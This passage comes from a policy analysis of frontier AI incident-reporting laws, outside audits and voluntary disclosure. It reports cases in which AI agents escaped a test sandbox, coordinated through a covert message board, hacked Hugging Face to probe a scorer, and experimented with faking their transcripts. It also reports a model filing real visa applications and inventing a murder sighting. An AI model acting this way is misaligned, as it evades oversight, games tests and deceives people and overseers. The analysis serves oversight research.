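The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer put in place. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the same wording from New York's law. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena find each part uncertain.

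- Deception: the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The evaluation: OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, it did not design the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so this part is arguably met.
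- Catastrophic risk: this is the hardest part to satisfy. Better hacking skills increase the possible consequences of what an agent does, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a breach with limited financial losses is a long way from mass injury.

A state lawyer could answer the last point by noting that the definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes unsupervised cyberattacks, and that these agents had just carried one out. That argument seems reasonable, but a developer's lawyers could just as reasonably reject it. Arnold and Llerena object to making a basic report depend on such questions. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what an incident implies about future risk, without the details that a report is supposed to provide. In those cases, the duty to report arises only after someone has done the investigation it was meant to start.

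In this case the lack of a reporting duty delayed public disclosure little, if at all. Even if OpenAI had discovered the attack on 7 July, the first day of the period that outside investigators later examined, its announcement on 21 July would have met California's 15-day deadline. The gap looks more serious in the Medicare incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded that intrusion by 12 August, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August and a 15-day deadline by 27 August, but OpenAI emailed Australia on 10 September. However, Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition, and the Medicare break-in, which injured nobody, does not seem to have clearly met it either.

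A report to California would not necessarily have helped Australia either. SB 53 allows the state to pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments or the organisations whose systems a model has entered.

Europe handled the Hugging Face breach differently. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta write. It is unclear there too whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because it arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Developers that sign the Code of Practice promise to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

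The bigger difference is that European officials can demand more information when a report is thin. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these developers. It can send them binding requests for documents and information, and can fine a company that ignores a request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. SB 53 requires California's office to review the reports it receives, and lets a developer amend its report if it learns more, but gives the office no express power to demand further details. If a report is vague, the office has to rely on the company to volunteer more or on the attorney general to find a violation.

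### Repairing the duty

Arnold and Llerena would first require companies to report a wider range of events, covering those likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Companies would have to report any deception or loss of control, but also events that involve neither. They would have to report the theft of a model even if it harmed nobody. Arnold and Llerena also want the duties to cover unreleased models, because these are often the most capable and may run with fewer safeguards.

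This trigger also has a weakness, because a developer would have to judge what would surprise a regulator and could get that wrong, by mistake or on purpose. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow rulemaking powers so it could clarify the categories and drop events that have become familiar. New York has partly done this with a new office that can issue regulations and will charge developers fees to cover its costs. The original act would have sent the safety documents to the attorney general instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

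Reports would also have to contain more than a date and a short statement, which would have answered almost none of the questions outside experts had after the Hugging Face breach. The experts needed to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how the agents' safeguards differed from those of public models. They also wanted to know how OpenAI had detected the attack, whether it had seen similar incidents before, how soon it had warned those affected, and when it planned to restart testing. Officials often cannot know beforehand what they will need to ask, so Arnold and Llerena would also give them powers to investigate.

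Detailed reports take more work, and the staff who would write them may be trying to stop the attack. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest a brief notice at first and a full account once the company has dealt with the event. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports. They also warn against tying the duty to report to a company's own risk assessment unless the law sets minimum standards for the assessment, because a developer could otherwise avoid reporting by doing a superficial one.

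Finally, the information has to reach people who can use it. A state agency may lack the staff to interpret a report on an unreleased model, and the federal government will usually handle matters of national security. Arnold and Llerena find it odd that some state laws restrict agencies from passing on what they learn about internal use. They also want the United States to exchange selected information with allies. Article 78(5) of the AI Act already allows confidentiality agreements for this purpose with countries outside the EU. They favour publication where secrecy is unnecessary, because academics, online sceptics and employees of rival companies asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach.

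### The White House demand

The federal government had no reporting law of its own when Anthropic disclosed a new set of incidents in October 2026. In one, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page did not load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, 19 in August and one in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. PJ Media dates the August batch to 2025, while Hoefer's account suggests that all 20 were filed in 2026. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

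In another test, on 18 July, a Claude model came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. A spam filter caught the message before homicide detectives saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 81-day delay by six days.

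Both cases caused little harm but drew a strong political response. On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had just set up to coordinate federal AI policy, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. They demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with those affected and the public, and expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to TVN24's Polish report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over the developers.

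The demand probably does not create a legal duty. The statement did not specify a penalty or any way of checking compliance. No federal law requires developers to report such incidents, and the task force is not a regulator, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary, points out. Prosecutors would have difficulty using the main federal hacking law because it requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, and a company whose agent accessed a government website can say that nobody intended it to.

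Officials can still apply some pressure. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unsafe products under existing law. The Justice Department has created its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and set enforcement priorities. Its founding memorandum, dated 13 October, makes it the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A developer might therefore report to stay on good terms with officials who could investigate it for other reasons. But it would have no definition or deadline to follow, and a later administration could drop the demand as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

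The government has since begun to design a reporting system. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave the job to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The system is meant to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (in which users get a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules.

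One day later, three federal agencies concerned with technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity published guidance that supplies some of the missing definitions. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator has set. The definition includes incidents that affect no one outside the company, but excludes those in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. The agencies define near misses separately and offer channels for reporting both near misses and control incidents. They also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, and find the root cause before restarting a system.

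This definition deals with much of what Arnold and Llerena criticised. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, and the Medicare break-in probably would too. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. Nobody has to establish deception or a raised risk of catastrophe first, but the guidance is voluntary.

SB 53 could partly change that. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own incident rules if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but it violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. A voluntary federal system could therefore become binding on the companies that opt into it, if Michael's design is strict enough for California to accept.

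The task force has meanwhile become more conciliatory. To encourage reporting, its officials urged agencies at a November meeting to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months. They argued that older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report relaying Bloomberg. Michael was still working on the reporting protocols with the companies. A month earlier, the task force had warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification, so developers have had reason to wonder which position will last.

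The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September does not fill the gap. It commits them to find and fix safety problems, but Delo notes that it neither requires them to notify a regulator nor sets deadlines. At talks with the government around the beginning of December, the companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess their compliance with the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

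### A federal bill and an Australian regulator

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, has proposed a federal reporting requirement. His AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Department of Commerce decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. In the most serious cases, the department would then have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours, according to Moran's press release, reprinted in the Gladewater Mirror, a local newspaper.

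The bill would require developers to report certain events even if they cause no deaths or billion-dollar losses. These include attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, abilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own. The Hugging Face agents' escape from the environment OpenAI had confined them to would probably count as an attempt to evade oversight, if the department had designated their models in time. Developers could file an incomplete report in good faith and add to it later, so they could no longer justify a delay by saying they were still checking the facts, as OpenAI did over the Medicare portal.

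Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supports the bill because it would give the government reliable information about dangerous models "without dictating how companies innovate". He almost directly answers Depp, who expects limited oversight to expand into control. Still, the bill lets officials choose the models, and they would need to revise that choice regularly as the technology improves. Congress has not passed the bill, which Delo describes as stalled. Tam confirms in *United States*, a legal summary from late November 2026, that none of the federal proposals on incident reporting has become law.

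The delay also affects diplomacy. In September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for their governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Delo observes that both governments must first obtain the information, and that neither country's leading companies currently provide what the governments would need.

Australia's plan goes further than the American proposals. On 10 November, Albanese announced that the new regulator would enforce legal standards for every frontier company that wants to operate there. The standards would require companies to have security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment, and to identify and manage serious risks. According to ABC News, companies would also have to notify the government rapidly of incidents such as "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

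That trigger appears to be the broadest discussed here. Read literally, it would cover the Medicare break-in, the failed attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare, and many trivial cases in which a model did something its developer had not wanted. The drafters will have to decide which cases must be reported, whether the deadline runs from when a model misbehaves or from when somebody notices, and who receives the reports.

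The government has promised fines but has not given amounts. It has accepted all the recommendations of its inquiry into the breach, including possible changes to criminal law, because it is unclear whether the break-in violated any existing Australian law. Most frontier developers are based abroad, so Australia's strongest lever may be the condition it attaches to operating in the country. That would give OpenAI a reason to report an intrusion into an Australian server even if the responsible model was experimental, located in California and not for sale to Australians.

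## The case for sending examiners inside

Even under a reporting duty as broad as Australia's, the company writes the report. If something important is missing, the regulator cannot tell whether the company overlooked it or left it out on purpose. Supporters of inspection therefore want someone independent to look at the evidence itself.

Sending examiners inside meets part of Hayek's objection, because they go to where the knowledge is. An examiner who sits near the testers can ask why one of them distrusts a score, and can follow up on answers that a form would not capture. Bank regulators already station examiners in large banks' offices, because a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic used this comparison in October 2026 to explain why it was letting outside evaluators in, and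 admitted that the comparison was imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for the state, and the bank cannot remove them.

A company's own account can also be weaker than it looks. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

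### What each kind of access can establish

Anyone can test a public product without asking the company. Such tests show how the product behaves for ordinary users on the day of the test. They reveal little about what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and nothing about the company's unreleased models. Testing ChatGPT, for example, could not have revealed the experimental agent that entered the Medicare portal.

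With a private interface, testers still connect to a model on the developer's computers, but they get more access than customers do. The developer may let them try several versions, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the model produces a working cyberattack, the testers have shown that it can, but a failure shows less because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. They may also have to take the company's word that the version they tested is the one it uses.

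Access to a model's internals means being allowed to inspect its weights and the intermediate values it computes, or to train it further. With this access, examiners can look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and estimate the worst that someone could do with a stolen copy. But they cannot learn from the weights whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from its monitoring system.

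Examiners need access to documents and staff. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can show what a company knew, when it knew it and whether it followed its own rules. But the company usually selects the documents and often the interviewees, so an examiner who suspects concealment has to look for gaps, for instance by comparing the computing power the company controls with the amount its declared projects have used.

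In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is right about the thing examined but misleading about the company. They describe four ways this can happen. An auditor may approve a flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company, as an auditor of OpenAI's products might have done in June. The company may add a tool or relax a filter after the test. Its public interface may be secure while its stored weights are not. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

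### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, and an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep but secure access to non-public information for both. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. They do not grade the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

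| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| What auditors see | A private interface to one system; a few internal documents | Some model internals; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | The internals of all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice |
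| What they can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| What they can miss | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Entirely new methods of evasion |
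| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone reached in practice, and it would not count as an audit in some other industries. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with present technology, though large investments might make both possible during 2027.

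The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money does not look like the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year. A bigger difficulty is that auditors at the first two levels assume the company is not actively deceiving them. They would therefore be much more useful with a careless or overconfident developer than with one that has decided to hide something.

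Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, once led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing. These authors stand to benefit from demand for audits, but they are also among the few people who have tried to do one.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

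The best-documented example of outsiders examining a developer's records is the investigation that followed the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found and how OpenAI let them work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but the company invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

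The examiners received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

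The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and noticed, through a software repository they all used, that other agents were working in parallel. One of them turned part of the repository into a message board. Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

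Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they expected the automatic scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built a transcript check.

None of this was apparent from outside. The agents already had a way to produce the test answers, though Arnold and Llerena had reasonably supposed in July that they were trying to obtain them. The investigators also found that agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, all of them small experiments. That evidence bears directly on whether a model deceived its developer, which could help determine whether California's law requires a report. In six days, three people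 with access to the records learned more about that question than outside lawyers could have learned from any public statement.

The repeat visits mattered too. On the first two, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some they already had. They realised only then that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. To test whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

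Much remained unchecked, partly because of the terms and partly because of the material.

- The period: OpenAI defined it as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- The questions: the two sides agreed on seven. They left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned repairs were adequate and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI and described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
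- The model: OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not run experiments on it.
- The records: OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.
- The reading: many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators had to hand most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time.

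Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites the last of these limits as a reason to doubt the study. The criticism is fair, though readers know of these limits mainly because the investigators described them. A regulator would face the same difficulty. If agents produce more text than people can read, even an examiner with full access has to trust an automated reader. In this case, the reader was a model from the company under investigation, and one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack.

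### Governments, private auditors and embedded evaluators

Government institutes have little financial reason to please a developer. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially less. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But developers can refuse them access, so an institute that publishes harsh findings might have more trouble getting access to the next model.

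Private organisations can often hire specialists more easily than a government can, because they can pay more. They can also work with several companies. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot study described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI has tried a testing method with Google in which the company cannot see the evaluator's questions. This prevents a developer from training its model to pass the test.

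Embedded evaluators go further by working inside a company over a longer period. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in. Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". The two companies have since carried out these pledges quite differently.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may publicly disagree with a removal. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages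 its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague.

These terms give evaluators more freedom than the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

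OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

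*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Conditions are also tighter than at Anthropic. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the staff's internal Slack messages. She thinks assessors need to talk to employees because "they help you find your blind spots".

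OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Apollo may also tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. So far, OpenAI has set up several useful research projects but has not given any outside assessor the access an employee has.

Employees will also need to feel free to talk. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his description.

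### The auditor's paymaster

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. This is an old worry in accounting, where an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year, even if the fee does not depend on the result.

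The strongest evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit environmental audits by outside firms that they chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly split 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they changed several things at once: they assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

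Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

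The experiment shows that an audit market can fail almost completely when the audited firms choose and pay their auditors, and that better incentives can fix much of the problem. It does not show which of the changes caused the improvement. The remedy would also be harder to apply to AI. Engineers can check a chimney reading by taking a second one, but no instrument measures the true risk of a model. Assigning auditors at random is difficult with a handful of developers and hardly more auditors. Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it, which probably helps explain why honest reports led to cleaner air.

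Repeat measurement may be the easiest part to copy. A second team with the same access could redo part of an audit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could inspect auditors this way. They also discuss funding audits through insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but don't recommend any of these because evidence is scarce. AAL-3 would already bar the audited company from paying for the audit.

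A reviewer who takes no fee can still depend on developers. METR took no money for its investigation of OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it needs good relationships with developers. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information and limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They stand by their conclusions, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May shows that an unpaid reviewer can publish an unwelcome verdict. Still, as long as developers could refuse entry, this kind of pressure would persist even without financial conflicts of interest.

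### Scarce auditors and leaks

Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI in January 2026. Apollo had 15 to 20 staff, so the six-person team it is assembling for OpenAI would have taken 30% to 40% of them. METR, with 21 to 50 staff, now works inside both companies. The usual rules on independence fit such a small field badly. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence, and an auditor with only a few possible clients can hardly stay below that.

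Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that the embedded teams are large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers to enlarge the pool of auditors. They warn that audit quality will fall if the law requires more audits than competent people can perform.

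Every additional examiner is another person who could leak. Model weights and details of training are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for rivals. Companies can give examiners monitored computers, have them work on the premises and bind them by contract. Some software lets both sides keep their secrets, but by January developers had tried it only on small systems.

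One reason to use outside examiners is that someone who has seen several companies could notice a problem they share. Precautions against leaks can prevent this. According to Clubic, METR's team at Anthropic is kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Stricter separation leaves an organisation less able to compare its teams' findings.

Outside testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two external partners. Outside testers sometimes work with weakened safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, so their security has to be as good as the developer's.

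### Audit laws

The embedded schemes rest on private contracts, and a regulator will normally learn from them only what the evaluators publish. Of the three states with reporting duties, Illinois is the first to require audits as well. From 1 January 2028, SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. MINT Research notes that AVERI endorsed the bill.

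These will be compliance audits, in which the auditor checks whether the company has done what the law and its own policies require. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have some kind of policy. A developer with a weak policy could therefore pass. Developers will also hire their own auditors, much as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

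Two Californian bills from 2025 addressed other parts of the problem. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have taken complaints about their conduct.

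The European Union leaves less to the developer's choice. Companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. The AI Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a Union-wide risk. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The AI Office may appoint independent experts, though it would have to recruit them from the same small pool that developers are already hiring from.

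## The case for voluntary disclosure and exchange among firms

An official who can fine a developer, or an examiner stationed in its offices, may learn something that later costs the company money. Supporters of voluntary disclosure think this risk leads companies to say as little as they can. They expect firms to share more, earlier and in better detail, with people who cannot punish them and who can offer useful information in return.

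### What a competitor can do with a warning

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes the industry's version of this argument in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which is continuous and goes in both directions. Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum expects firms to hold back if sharing could expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It would therefore define reportable incidents narrowly and leave most near misses and odd results to voluntary channels.

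Companies that would have to file the reports benefit from narrow duties, but they may still be right to favor them. In the invented example of the tester who traced a misleading score to a faulty tool, an engineer at another company who uses the same tool would understand her message at once and could repeat his own tests that afternoon. Neither would have to decide whether the fault was a critical safety incident, and under the state laws it would not be one. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* adds that a developer's legal and communications staff might let colleagues send sensitive research to other developers even when they would not approve its publication.

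The incidents of 2026 give this case some support. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had breached and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already required reporting. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet their state's reporting threshold.

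Some of the developers' disclosures were less voluntary than they look, since Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI did and Google made its disclosure after a newspaper asked. GovAI's conclusion is nearly the opposite of the Forum's. It wants stronger reporting regimes because the investigations that companies agreed to were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered.

### Why silence can be costly

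Economists have a more general reason to expect firms to disclose without a legal duty. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that sceptical customers can push nearly every seller into revealing what it knows, a result called unravelling. It assumes that a seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, perhaps because customers can check its claims or courts punish false ones.

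Suppose five developers have run the same safety test, and their models scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Customers know that every developer has a score, but they don't know which score belongs to which developer. They will pay $10 million for each point they expect a model to have. If no developer publishes its score, customers expect the average of 3 and pay each developer $30 million.

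- The developers with 4 and 5 publish, because they then get $40 million and $50 million.
- Customers infer that the silent developers have 1, 2 or 3. They now expect 2 and pay $20 million, so the developer with 3 publishes and gets $30 million.
- Silence now suggests a 1 or a 2 and earns $15 million, so the developer with 2 publishes and gets $20 million.
- Only the developer with 1 stays silent, and customers know why.

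The process can stop early if disclosure is expensive. Publishing takes staff time and may give away secrets. If publishing costs $12 million, the developers with 4 and 5 still publish. The one with 3 would keep only $18 million by publishing, so it stays silent alongside the two worst and collects $20 million.

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that disclosure can also stop because outsiders do not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose there are many developers, and half never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Their models are as safe on average as the others' models. A silent developer may be hiding a bad score or have no score, so customers expect about 2.6 points and pay about $26 million. Developers that scored 3 or higher publish their results. Those that scored 1 or 2 stay silent and earn more than their models are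 worth, because customers cannot tell them from firms that never ran the test.

AI developers fit Dye's version well. Outsiders could not distinguish the 55 days in which OpenAI's staff had not noticed the Medicare break-in from the 29 days in which they knew and had not told Australia. Dye took it as given which firms have evidence, but a real company can choose not to look for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that legal scholars have warned that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could help someone sue them for negligence.

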